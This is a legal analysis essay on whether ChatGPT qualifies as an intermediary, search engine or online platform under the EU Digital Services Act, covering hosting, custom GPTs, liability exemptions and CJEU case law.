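The DSA covers a service that searches the web only if the service is an intermediary. Intermediaries handle information that other people supply, but ChatGPT writes its own answers. Unless composing an answer from retrieved web pages counts as handling other people's information, the designation needs some other basis in the act.

Before the designation, Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the three basic categories of intermediary service (mere conduit, caching and hosting). He found the idea of designating it "a bit surprising".

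### Who supplies the answer

Marco Bassini of Tilburg University has developed this objection furthest. In an April 2026 Verfassungsblog article, he and Andrea Palumbo trace the three categories to the e-Commerce Directive, the EU's 2000 law on online services. Legislators gave intermediaries special treatment because intermediaries, unlike publishers, have no editorial control over what their users post. Users write the posts that a social network may rank and recommend, whereas a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt. Bassini and Palumbo argue that if generating the answer is a creative activity, the chatbot's provider is a content provider and therefore not an intermediary. Lorente and Gardhouse report a similar argument from Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that users request information through their prompts but can hardly be said to provide it.

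Bassini returned to the question after the designation, in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore. He wrote that an intermediary remains essentially neutral towards the content it handles and so has no editorial responsibility for it. Google and Bing fit this description because other people generally write the pages they list. Whether ChatGPT fits depends on whether it is compiling other people's content or engaging in editorial activity, and the line between the two is fine. He thought the Commission could defend its classification on the ground that Article 3(j) allows results in any format, and he gave that argument some weight.

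The rule on format concerns what a result may look like, not who supplied it. A publisher can deliver its own articles in any format without becoming an intermediary.

The neutrality objection is also weaker than it appears. The definitions in Article 3(g) mention neither neutrality nor editorial control, which matter mainly when a court decides whether an intermediary is exempt from liability. Recital 18 withholds the exemption for information the intermediary itself provides, including information for which it has editorial responsibility. This rule would be unnecessary if a service stopped being an intermediary as soon as it produced its own information. OpenAI can therefore write text and still run an intermediary service, provided the service also handles information from others.

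It is harder to say how much of ChatGPT does that. João Pedro Quintais, who described ChatGPT in The Next Web as part search engine, part platform and part publisher, suggests one way to divide it. The search and platform parts could be intermediary services while the publishing part stays outside the act, since recital 15 allows one product to contain services of different kinds. This kind of division works well for a newspaper's website, where readers' comments and the paper's own articles are separate.

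It works less well for ChatGPT, which can search and publish in the same paragraph. In an answer about new CCR8 drugs, one sentence may closely paraphrase a company's press release, the next may combine two journal abstracts, and a third may come from the model's training or be a mistake that appears in no source. The first sentence is close to the extract Google shows from a page, but no third party supplied the information in the mistaken one.

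Article 3(g) helps the Commission in one respect, because it refers to "information" rather than text, and a paraphrase can convey a company's information in new words. But the article also requires a "recipient of the service" to have provided the information, and the drug company may have put its press release on its own website without ever dealing with OpenAI.

Google has the same problem, since it lists many pages that nobody submitted to it. One answer is that website owners are recipients too, because the act's definition includes people who use a service to make information accessible. Recital 77 gives this some support. It excludes the owners of indexed websites from a search engine's *active* recipients because they do not actively engage with the service, which leaves room for them to be passive recipients. This is weak support for such an important premise, but the argument would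 apply to ChatGPT search about as well as it does to Google.

### How search engines lost their own category

Legislators knew that search engines fitted the categories badly. The e-Commerce Directive had no liability exemption specifically for them, although American law had one. IFPI (2022), the record industry's international trade body, explained in a lobbying paper that a search engine qualified for an existing exemption only if that exemption covered what it was doing with the content in question. The Commission kept this case-by-case approach in its original proposal for the DSA.

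Others wanted a clearer rule, including the Czech search company Seznam (2021). In an open letter on its blog in July 2021, Seznam opposed treating search engines as hosts. It compared them with caching services, because both store information only temporarily to make its transmission more efficient. It also pointed out that a search engine can remove a link but not the page behind it.

That second point is a good reason to doubt that search engines host the pages they list. The comparison with caching is less convincing. Under the act, a caching service keeps copies for the "sole purpose" of passing information on more efficiently, whereas a search engine also uses its copies to decide which pages to show and in what order. The mere conduit category fits no better, because the reader's browser fetches the page directly from the website.

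The member states' solution was to add a fourth category. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), its negotiating position of November 2021, listed online search engines in Article 2(f) alongside mere conduit, caching and hosting. The definitions of the other three still referred to information provided by a recipient, but the definition of a search engine had no such condition. It required only that users could search, in principle, all websites and receive results. Article 4 exempted search results from liability on the same conditions as caching, including that the provider "does not modify the information".

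Buri and van Hoboken noted in *The General Approach of the Council on the Digital Services Act* that people had been asking for clarity on search engines for more than a decade. They thought the caching exemption raised fewer problems for freedom of expression than holding search engines to the standards for hosts. The European Parliament was more cautious and proposed only a recital suggesting that some search engine activities could count as caching. IFPI opposed both versions and called the Council's "technically incorrect".

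In March 2022 the French government, which then chaired the Council, suggested a compromise in *Piste de compromis sur les dispositions relatives aux moteurs de recherche (2022)*. It would have applied the caching exemption only to elements "strictly limited to locating the information" the user had asked for. A search engine could still be a host for the advertisements it stored for advertisers.

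None of this is in the articles of the final act. The list of intermediary services no longer has a fourth category, and the article on caching no longer mentions search engines. The Council had also added search engines to recital 5, but in the adopted text on the Council of the European Union's website, that recital names only the original three categories.

Under the Council's text, ChatGPT search would have been an intermediary service by definition. Lawyers would have argued only about liability, and OpenAI would have struggled to show that a service that rewrites web pages does not modify them. Under the final text, lawyers can dispute whether ChatGPT search is an intermediary service at all.

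Lorente and Gardhouse infer from this that search engines must belong to one of the other three categories, but another explanation is possible. The legislators may have failed to agree and gone back to judging each activity separately, as under the e-Commerce Directive. That would fit the conditional wording of recital 28 better.

A court would still have to interpret the act as covering Google Search, because the act explicitly imposes duties on search engines and EU courts avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of its effect. According to Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, writing for Verfassungsblog, the Commission identified Google Search and Bing as intermediary services under Article 3(g) when it designated them. If Google qualifies because it locates other people's pages, there is a good argument that ChatGPT search does too, since it also locates pages before it writes about them.

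### Does storing the question make ChatGPT a host?

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that storing queries is a form of hosting. If so, ChatGPT could be an intermediary regardless of who supplies its answers. Their argument is stronger for ChatGPT than for a conventional search engine, because ChatGPT's users can return to an old conversation, continue it and share it.

They also note that Recital 14 refers to a platform user's "direct request" to disseminate information to the public, while the act uses weaker language about storage. An implied request might therefore be enough for hosting. That is reasonable for a saved conversation, but less so for a temporary chat, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days, because a user who chooses one has, if anything, asked OpenAI not to keep it.

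However, storing a question does not make the answer information provided by the user. The researcher who asks about CCR8 drugs provides the question, but the drug names and trial results in the reply come from elsewhere. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's outputs do not meet the criteria for hosting.

According to Lorente and Gardhouse, *Is it a Platform?* (Botero Arcila, 2023) compares ChatGPT, which stores queries and user information on its servers, to Google's AdWords, which operates as a hosting service. But Google stores an advertisement that the advertiser wrote and shows that same advertisement to the public, whereas ChatGPT stores the user's prompt and shows the user an answer it generated. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi similarly treat a chatbot's storage of feedback as hosting because the feedback helps to personalise results, but the results are again different from what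 the chatbot stored.

The argument could also apply to far too many services. An online shop stores its customers' addresses, and an airline stores its passengers' meal choices. If an implied request to store something were enough, most websites with user accounts would be hosting services, and limiting the Act to intermediaries would exclude very little. Lorente and Gardhouse partly avoid this problem by requiring storage to be a key function of the service. ChatGPT's conversation history might pass that test, but Google's record of past queries probably would not.

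A better version of their argument is that Article 3(j) requires the service to be an intermediary but does not require the search results to be the information it hosts. ChatGPT hosts conversations and searches the web, so one service could meet both conditions. A critic would reply, citing recital 15, that the conversation archive is a hosting service and the part that writes answers is a separate service outside the act. This reply is not decisive, because the two parts are closely connected: ChatGPT uses the earlier messages in a conversation to write the next answer.

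Even so, this would be an odd basis for the designation, because the Commission would be using the storage of users' questions to regulate ChatGPT's answers. Lorente and Gardhouse write that the main systemic risks arise from prompts and from custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users build, but their examples are mostly about what ChatGPT writes, such as instructions for fraud.

### Reading the act by function

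Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi argue that what a service does should matter more than its formal category. They think the Commission's "functional approach" to the term "provider" in its X decision would also support designating services that search, "regardless of their technical architecture".

The X decision is little help to them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), which a US congressional committee released in January 2026, is addressed to three companies and to Elon Musk personally. According to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026), the Commission identified the companies and Musk as the provider by borrowing from competition law, which can treat a group of companies and their controlling shareholder as a single economic unit. X had been a designated platform since 2023, so the Commission did not need a functional approach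 to decide what kind of service it was.

The phrase "regardless of their technical architecture" is also hard to reconcile with recital 29, under which a service's category depends solely on its technical functionalities. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi look instead at the purpose a service has for its users. The two approaches lead to the same category when ChatGPT retrieves pages from the web, but may lead to different ones when it answers from its training.

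Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi also argue that because the act is based on risk, authorities should read its definitions in light of harms such as those chatbots may do to media pluralism. EU courts do consider a law's purpose. But they overstate the point when they write that designation depends on identifying systemic risks, because Article 33 contains no such condition.

Recital 119 of the AI Act is better support for the Commission. In it, the Parliament and the Council accept that AI systems may be provided as intermediary services, or as parts of them, within the meaning of the DSA, and they give the example of a chatbot that searches the web. This counts against any argument that a service which writes its own answers can never be an intermediary, although the recital does not specify which of the three categories such a chatbot would fall into.

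Tobias Mast, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Germany, considers the classification reasonable. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), he says the DSA is a good fit in principle because it aims at a safe and trustworthy online environment and covers the full range of online services. But EU lawmakers designed it for services that distribute other people's content. Conventional search engines were already a special case, and chatbots are even more of one because they also create content. Mast concludes that some provisions do not fit perfectly. His view of the act as a whole is sensible, but it does not identify which part of Article 3(g) covers ChatGPT.

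Bassini and Palumbo also favour applying the DSA to generative AI, despite their objection. They think it would be paradoxical if the Commission could act against Grok because it is built into X, but not against a standalone chatbot. Their reasons are about what the law should achieve. They would accept either the DSA or a special regime modelled on it. The special regime would make most sense if the DSA turned out not to cover chatbots.

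### What a court could settle

When Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi wrote in February 2026, no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI. Even if the designation's legal basis is doubtful, it binds OpenAI unless the EU courts annul it. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI and the Commission both already treated ChatGPT as a search engine before the designation. Their agreement cannot make ChatGPT an intermediary, but it makes a lawsuit between them less likely.

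The question could also reach the EU's Court of Justice through a national court. If someone sued OpenAI over a false statement in one of ChatGPT's answers and OpenAI claimed an intermediary's exemption from liability, the national court could ask the Court of Justice whether ChatGPT is an intermediary service. Another chatbot provider could also raise the issue by challenging its own designation.

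The Court of Justice would probably accept that ChatGPT is an intermediary when it searches the web, because the Digital Services Act is plainly meant to cover search engines and the AI Act was written on the assumption that some of them will be chatbots. It is much harder to defend calling ChatGPT an intermediary when it answers from training alone, because it retrieves no one else's page. The Commission would then have to argue that ChatGPT is an intermediary because it stores the user's conversation.

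## Does ChatGPT meet the definition of an online platform?

Even if storing conversations makes ChatGPT a hosting service, it is an online platform under Article 3(i) only if it also disseminates its users' information to the public at their request. Most of what people do in ChatGPT stays private, so most of ChatGPT falls outside the definition. Custom GPTs, which users build and can share, come closest to meeting it, but OpenAI is now retiring them.

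### What turns a host into a platform

Under Article 3(k), disseminating information to the public means making it available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties" at the request of the user who provided it. Recital 14 explains that the service's users in general must be able to reach the information easily, without further action by the person who provided it, whether or not anyone actually looks at it.

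Information that people must register or join a group to see counts as public only if the service admits them automatically, without a person deciding whom to let in. Email and private messaging fall outside the definition because the sender chooses a finite number of recipients. The user must also have directly asked for the information to be disseminated, so leaking users' files does not make a service a platform.

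Reddit is clearly an online platform, because people post in its public communities for anyone to read. Roblox is a slightly less obvious case. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, writes that much of the games industry assumed the act did not concern it, because its business was entertainment. But Roblox users build games and publish them for tens of millions of other people to play. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that a service's social functions matter more than whether it is called a game, and that the Commission was right to consider what services let people do today. Applying the same approach to ChatGPT means looking at its features in the second half of 2026, several of which had changed since scholars first wrote about them.

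### Private answers and saved conversations

When the researcher asks ChatGPT about CCR8 drugs, only the researcher sees the answer. Thousands of other people may ask the same question and get much the same answer, but no user has asked ChatGPT to pass information on to them. ChatGPT could therefore repeat a false claim about a drug to all of them without disseminating it to the public as the act defines the term.

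A saved conversation is more like a document in a private online folder. Storing it may be hosting, but nobody else can see it. Lorente and Gardhouse agree that user prompts do not currently meet the requirement of public dissemination. They add that this could change, noting that Meta began letting users share their chatbot conversations publicly in 2025.

### Shared links

ChatGPT users can also create a link to a conversation. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that anyone with a link from a personal account can view the conversation, including supported images and uploaded files. The page shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link, and visitors who continue it do so in a private copy. Users can share scheduled tasks in a similar way, so that others can run the same instructions from their own accounts. Links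 from business and university workspaces are not public, because they open only for members of the same workspace.

A shared link from a personal account is harder to classify. Nobody approves the visitors, which is a reason to call the page public. But ChatGPT has no directory of shared conversations, and OpenAI does not intend search engines to index them. People can reach the page only if someone gives them the address. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that shared links do not meet the definition, although OpenAI would only have to add something like a public gallery to change that.

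A similar dispute exists over large group chats on messaging services. Three University of Amsterdam students, Tona, Beckers and van de Geer (2025), describe two readings of recital 14 in *Group Chats, Public Platforms?*, a policy paper for a Dutch regulator. Under the strict reading, which they associate with the legal scholar Sara Eskens, the test is how a service controls access, so a private group does not become public when a member posts the invitation link on a website. Under the flexible reading, which they find closer to the act's aims, authorities should also consider how many people the service reaches in practice and its effect on society.

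Tona and colleagues support the flexible reading with copyright cases in which the EU's Court of Justice decided who counts as "a public". The court held that hotel guests watching television in their rooms were a public because they were a changing and indeterminate group, but that a dentist's patients hearing music in the waiting room were not. The comparison has limits, since copyright law protects authors and the court has said little about the word "dissemination" in the DSA.

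Under the hotel test, a shared conversation could count as public, because its readers may be strangers and their number is unlimited. The strict reading does not clearly exclude it either, because OpenAI shows the page to anyone with the link, whereas an administrator controls who joins a WhatsApp group. But recital 14 also requires the information to be easily accessible without further action by the user, and a page that nobody can find does not meet that condition until the user sends out the link. If the researcher posts the link on Reddit, Reddit is mainly what makes the conversation easy to find. Lorente and Gardhouse are therefore probably right about links as they work now.

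They would have had a harder case in the summer of 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*, Google briefly indexed public chat links that August, before OpenAI withdrew the feature that allowed it. During that time, strangers could find conversations without being sent a link.

ChatGPT wrote half of the conversation on a shared page, so it is unclear whether the user provides all of that information. A person who pastes an answer from ChatGPT into a Reddit post provides that answer to Reddit. A user who shares a conversation on a page hosted by OpenAI makes the same choice to publish, and so arguably provides the whole conversation. No court has considered this question.

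### Group chats

In November 2025 OpenAI began letting several people talk to ChatGPT and to one another in the same conversation. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that a user could add up to 20 people or invite them with a link. According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the chatbot followed the discussion and decided when to respond.

These chats are not open to the public, even though people can join through an invitation link. Each group has a fixed maximum of about 20 members, which is not a potentially unlimited audience even on the flexible reading. The act treats such groups as interpersonal communication, like a family's chat on a messaging app.

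Group chats had almost disappeared by the time of the designation. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* describes them as a pilot and states that nobody could create or join one from 9 July 2026. People already in a chat could keep using it until OpenAI made it read-only.

### Custom GPTs

Suppose the researcher builds a version of ChatGPT, called a custom GPT, to answer questions about immunotherapy trials. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a custom GPT can contain written instructions, uploaded reference files and suggested opening questions, and can connect to outside services. Lorente and Gardhouse consider custom GPTs the clearest example of hosting in ChatGPT because the person who builds one deliberately gives OpenAI material to keep, whereas storage is a by-product of asking an ordinary question.

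The builder can then choose who has access. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists options ranging from invitation only to the GPT Store, a public directory inside ChatGPT. Any signed-in user can browse the public GPTs and start a conversation with one, without being selected by the builder. A builder who publishes in the store also directly requests dissemination. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that public GPTs meet the platform definition. They also count a GPT with hardly any users, because the test in recital 14 is availability, not actual readership.

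OpenAI's review of GPTs does not alter this. When OpenAI opened the store, it announced in *Introducing the GPT Store* that it would review GPTs by both human and automated means. But the human decisions mentioned in Recital 14 are only those about who may see the information, and deciding which GPTs may appear does not reduce the audience.

A better objection is that the public sees little of what a GPT's builder supplied. Visitors to a GPT's page can see its name, description and suggested questions, and perhaps the builder's name. They can chat with a public GPT but cannot open its settings, so they do not see the instructions. Most of what they read is text that OpenAI's model generates using those instructions and the builder's files. On a narrow view, the builder has published only a short description.

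The Commission's treatment of Roblox suggests an answer to this objection. Roblox players do not read a game's code either, yet the Commission regarded the games as content that users disseminate to the public. The comparison is inexact because a Roblox game follows its creator's design more closely than a language model follows a page of instructions. But the researcher's GPT is meant to pass on what the trial reports contain, and even its description alone is information that a user supplied and that is available to everyone. Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument on the main part of the definition.

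But their argument matters much less in practice than it did when they published it in February 2026. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on all plans and move their creators to plugins, which also combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. People with personal accounts, including paid ones, can no longer create or publish GPTs. This restriction predates the designation, since a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted it on 18 August.

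Business and university customers could still create GPTs if their settings allowed it. For the large organisations affected by the first stage of the retirement, creation ended on 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date is 11 December, though some have until February 2027. On 31 August, ChatGPT still offered the public GPTs that people had published earlier, but most users could no longer add new ones. Lorente and Gardhouse's reasoning will apply to plugins with little change if OpenAI lets users publish them to everyone, but it will not apply if people can share them only with colleagues.

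### The exception for minor features

When Lorente and Gardhouse quote the definition in Article 3(i), they leave out its exception, and they do not test custom GPTs against it, which is the largest gap in their case. Under the exception, a host is not a platform if public dissemination is a minor and "purely ancillary" feature of another service, or a minor part of the host's main service. This applies only if, for objective and technical reasons, people cannot use the feature without the other service, and if the provider has not combined the two to avoid the rules for platforms.

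Recital 13 gives the comments section of an online newspaper as an example of an extra, since readers come for the articles. Comments on a social network are different because they are not a minor part of the service, even though each one is attached to somebody else's post.

Shared links easily fit the exception because they are a convenience for people who use ChatGPT for something else, and there would be nothing to share without ChatGPT. So even if a court took the flexible view and found that a shared conversation was public, the links would probably not make ChatGPT a platform.

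Custom GPTs are harder to classify. Most people come to ChatGPT to use ChatGPT itself, so the store looks like an extra, as a comment section is to a newspaper. But a published GPT does not depend on the rest of ChatGPT the way a comment depends on an article, and some people may use one every day and ignore the rest of the service. It is hard to decide without usage figures, though OpenAI's decision to retire GPTs while keeping ChatGPT makes it easier to call them minor.

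The technical condition is also debatable. OpenAI says that GPTs work only inside ChatGPT and cannot be embedded in other websites. A critic could call this restriction a business decision, because OpenAI also sells developers the means to build similar assistants elsewhere. However, a newspaper could also move its comments to a separate website, and the act still uses comments as its example of the exception, so the condition cannot rule out every feature that could be offered separately. There is no sign that OpenAI put GPTs inside ChatGPT to escape the platform rules, so the exception probably covers them as they stood in late 2026.

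### An unknown number of users

If custom GPTs made ChatGPT a platform, the Commission could designate it as a very large one only if the platform had at least 45 million active recipients in the EU. OpenAI publishes a recipient count for ChatGPT's search function but not for GPTs or shared links. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that the platform's recipient count is unknown.

Lorente and Gardhouse suggest a way round the problem. Under Article 3(p), a platform's active recipients include anyone who has asked it to host information or has seen information that it hosts and disseminates. Lorente and Gardhouse treat every prompt as an implied request for storage, so if ChatGPT is a platform, they would count everyone who submits a prompt, even if the conversation stays private.

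The wording of Article 3(p) can be read to allow this, but the result is strange, because a directory that few people visited could make ChatGPT a very large platform on the basis of conversations that nobody disseminated. Recital 15 requires the rules to be applied service by service, which suggests counting only the people who build or use public GPTs. Tona and colleagues likewise think authorities may have to classify mixed services function by function.

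The threshold would be hard to reach on the narrower count. Roblox reported about 46.6 million monthly users in the EU and Reddit 57.2 million, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Public GPTs would need nearly as many EU users as Roblox. A feature of a service as large as ChatGPT could have that many, but nobody outside OpenAI can show that it does.

The Commission can ask OpenAI for the missing figure or use other information, so its absence is not a legal barrier. If the exception did not apply, OpenAI would have the ordinary duties of a platform for its public GPTs, even with fewer than 45 million users and without any decision by the Commission.

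### Could ChatGPT carry both labels?

Lorente and Gardhouse describe ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. They want it to be classed as both, and argue that OpenAI should assess and reduce the risks that come from each role.

Nothing in the act prevents this. Article 3(i) covers hosting services and Article 3(j) covers intermediary services, and neither excludes a service that meets the other definition. One product can also contain two services that are classified separately. This fits recital 15 better, and the Commission has done something similar with Google by designating its search engine and video site separately. But YouTube and Google Search are separate products, while a ChatGPT user can bring a custom GPT into an ordinary conversation by typing its name after an @ sign, so it would be difficult to separate the platform from the search engine.

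Lorente and Gardhouse find support in a 2025 Commission report, which observed that the categories of online platform and search engine "are becoming more and more intertwined". The remark shows that officials had noticed services that did not fit neatly into one category. It does not commit the Commission to placing a single service in both, and the following year the Commission classed ChatGPT only as a search engine.

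They also argue that ChatGPT poses risks as serious as those of existing platforms in all four areas that the act lists. This may be true, but a service has to meet the definition of a platform first. Their own comparison also shows that ChatGPT lacks the reposting and followers that spread harmful posts on social networks, a difference that matters for the platform label. The harm they describe comes mostly from answers that ChatGPT writes for one person at a time. OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks anyway as the provider of a very large search engine, so classing ChatGPT as a platform too would mainly add the ordinary duties of platforms.

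In 2023, Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine set out several ways the Commission could bring ChatGPT under the act, including treating it as a search engine. Writing for Tech Policy Press after the designation, they leave open whether or how the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. The platform label would suit it poorly, because chatting involves less publication than any other part of the service, and a designation based on custom GPTs would rest on a feature that most people can do without.

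### Why the Commission treats Grok differently

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, does much the same things as ChatGPT. But the Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine told Stieffatre in February 2026 that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, "as Grok is". The source did not say how it would have differed, but probably meant that such a chatbot would not need its own classification.

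The social network X was already a designated platform, so its duty to assess systemic risks also covers related systems such as its built-in chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 the Commission therefore included Grok in an investigation of X under the DSA, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a platform, a search engine or even an intermediary.

The difference also has a practical reason, which is that Grok's output can spread through X's feeds, while ChatGPT's output cannot spread that way within ChatGPT. When a user of X calls on Grok in a public thread, everyone who reads the thread sees the reply. ChatGPT replies to the person who asked, who needs a link or another service to show the reply to others.

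This reasoning applies to Grok inside X, but Grok also has its own website and app, which people use much as they use ChatGPT. If the standalone version gained enough European users, the Commission would have to decide how to class it, and its ability to search the web would suggest that it is a search engine too. If OpenAI added a public feed of conversations to ChatGPT, that feed would meet the main part of the platform definition. Once many people used the feed, OpenAI would struggle to call it a minor feature.

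## Would the platform label have shielded OpenAI from liability?

ChatGPT fits the definition of a platform poorly, which is reason enough for the Commission not to have used that label. The Next Web gave a different reason on 4 September 2026. Its article argued that platform law rests on safe harbour, the principle that a company is not liable for content that its users uploaded. According to the article, calling ChatGPT a platform would make the chatbot's answers start to look like other people's material that OpenAI merely hosts. By choosing the search engine label, the Commission avoided giving this "considerable prize" to a company that generates every word its product returns.

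The first two steps are roughly right but leave out the conditions. The third does not follow from the act. The fourth depends on the third and does not account for how much the two labels have in common.

### What Articles 4 to 6 protect

The DSA's safe harbours, which come from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, cover mere conduits (Article 4), caching services (Article 5) and hosts (Article 6). According to Recital 16, they gave new online services the legal certainty to grow, so The Next Web is right that they are a foundation of this area of law.

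A mere conduit is not liable for the information it transmits if it does not initiate the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or modify the information. A caching service must also leave the information unmodified, and must quickly remove its copy once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal. A host is not liable for what it stores at a user's request as long as it does not actually know that the material is illegal. If someone claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it.

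The Next Web's argument is about the hosting exemption, because every platform is a host. The exemption is only a partial shield. A host loses it by learning of illegal material and failing to act, and under Article 6(4) a court can order even an exempt host to stop an infringement. The exemption matters most when someone wants compensation for harm that occurred before the host knew about the material.

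Losing the exemption does not make a company liable either. Under Recital 17, the rules only establish when a provider cannot be held liable, and other EU or national law determines when it can. A person suing OpenAI over a false answer would still have to show that the answer was unlawful under, for example, national defamation law.

### The exemption does not come with the label

All three exemptions depend on what a service does with information provided by "a recipient of the service", not on the service's designation. In the text on the Council of the European Union's website, Articles 4 to 6 use the term "online platform" only in Article 6(3), which limits protection. A marketplace cannot use the Article 6 exemption against consumer law claims if it leads an average consumer to believe that it is supplying the product itself.

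Designation as a very large platform only adds duties, which the act keeps separate from liability. A forum with 200 members therefore has the same liability exemption as Reddit. Reddit can rely on the exemption for a user's post but not for an announcement that its own staff wrote.

A platform designation could still have had some effect in court. Article 82(3) forbids national courts from contradicting a Commission decision on the same matter. Since every platform is a host by definition, a court would have had to accept that at least part of ChatGPT is a hosting service. That would have helped OpenAI claim the hosting exemption in Article 6, but OpenAI would still have had to show that a user had provided the disputed sentence and that OpenAI had stored it at the user's request. A designation does not establish either point, because it is based on the number of users and the general features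 of the service.

The Commission could have classed ChatGPT as a platform without treating its answers as information that users provide and publish. Lorente and Gardhouse, for example, base their case for the platform label on custom GPTs, not on the model's answers. The Next Web's concern would be justified if the Commission had reasoned that users provide and publish the answers, because OpenAI's lawyers could then have quoted that reasoning in defamation cases.

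The search engine label does not rule out the liability exemptions, because recital 28 leaves them open to search engines that qualify as one of the three basic kinds of intermediary service. The label also presupposes that ChatGPT is an intermediary. If the platform label would have conceded that users supply ChatGPT's answers, then by the same reasoning the search engine label, which the Commission applied in August 2026, conceded that website owners supply them.

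### How neutral a host has to be

A company that stores its users' information can still lose the hosting exemption. Under recital 18, it does so if it goes beyond neutral, technical processing and plays an active role that gives it "knowledge of, or control over, that information". The Court of Justice developed this test under the e-Commerce Directive, mostly in disputes over trade marks and copyright.

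The first major case, *Google France* (2010), concerned AdWords, through which Google sold advertisements beside its search results. Louis Vuitton and other trade mark owners sued because advertisers had chosen their brand names as keywords, in some cases to sell imitations. As SCL's *Google AdWords* explains, Google stored the keywords, links and text of the advertisements for its customers, which is a form of hosting. The Court held that Google could rely on the exemption if its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", as quoted in CMS's *Trade mark infringement and intermediary liability* (2010). According to the barristers' chambers 5RB, charging for the service did not disqualify Google. However, Google's role in drafting the advertisers' messages was relevant, and the Court left the French courts to assess it.

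If a host can lose its neutrality by helping an advertiser word a message, OpenAI is in an even weaker position, because its model writes the whole message.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company sued eBay over listings that included counterfeits and products not meant for sale in Europe. According to the ruling, reproduced in IPKat's *L’Oréal v eBay Part II* (2011), a marketplace plays an active role when it helps sellers by "optimising the presentation of the offers for sale" or promoting those offers. Even a neutral marketplace could not escape damages if it knew of facts that should have alerted a diligent business to the unlawful listings. SCL's *L’Oréal v eBay* notes that the Court again left the assessment to national courts.

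When ChatGPT answers a question from web pages, it decides which facts to mention, in what order and with what emphasis. This resembles optimising a presentation, and goes further than eBay did in improving sellers' listings. The comparison is inexact, because eBay was helping the sellers, whereas ChatGPT helps the reader and usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages.

OpenAI would find more support in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). The music producer Frank Peterson had sued YouTube, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-hosting company Cyando, over works that users had uploaded without permission. Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred both disputes to the EU's Court of Justice (Cabrera Blázquez, *Court of Justice of the EU*, 2021). According to the EU court's press release, its main holding was that such operators do not in principle themselves communicate their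 users' illegal uploads to the public, unless they contribute to giving access beyond merely making the platform available (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment in Joined Cases C-682/18 YouTube, C-683/18 Cyando*, 2021).

On the hosting exemption, the Court held that YouTube did not gain specific knowledge of illegal videos just because it automatically indexed uploads, offered a search function and recommended videos. Recital 22 of the DSA now contains the same rule. OpenAI could argue by analogy that ChatGPT works automatically and that nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does.

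This is a reasonable reply on knowledge, but the test also covers control. YouTube may push a video to millions of people, but the uploader made the video. OpenAI trains and instructs the model that generates ChatGPT's words. OpenAI does not decide on each sentence, so a court could conclude that this influence is too general to count as control over a particular statement. *Google France* suggests otherwise, because the Court was concerned with who had drafted the message.

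### Russmedia and claims under data protection law

*Russmedia*, which the Court decided on 2 December 2025, makes the exemption less useful when a false statement is about a person. Someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number, all without her consent. The marketplace removed it quickly after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, according to GALA's *CJEU Russmedia platforms responsible for personal data in advertisements*. She won at first instance but lost on appeal, where the court treated the company as a mere host. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that a Romanian court of appeal then referred the case to the Court.

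The Court held that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning a person or company that decides why and how data are processed. Controllers must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to avoid those duties. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) says the judgment departs from long-standing case law because it requires some checks before a user's content goes online. The case arose under the e-Commerce Directive, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the same rules are now in Articles 4 to 6 and 8 of the DSA.

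A false statement about a named person is still personal data. Even if the Commission had classed ChatGPT as a platform and a court had accepted that its answers were users' content, the person named in an answer could still have brought a claim under the GDPR, and the hosting exemption would not have blocked it. The claimant would have had to show that OpenAI was a controller of the data in the answer. That seems easier than it was against Russmedia, since OpenAI's own system composed the text, but *Russmedia* concerned an advertisement that a user had written.

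In all of these cases, someone other than the defendant had supplied the material, so the Court could ask how much the defendant had done to it. If ChatGPT invents a claim, no one else has supplied it, and the neutrality test cannot apply. Recital 18 separately excludes information that comes from the provider itself.

### German courts on AI answers

German courts have begun to decide who is legally responsible for statements that an AI system writes. On 23 September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction over a post by Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). In a reply to a user of X, Grok's account had named organisations that supposedly depended on state funding, and claimed that Campact, a campaigning association, received a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. The company behind the account,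 which Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* identifies as xAI, had a chance to respond but offered no evidence on the point.

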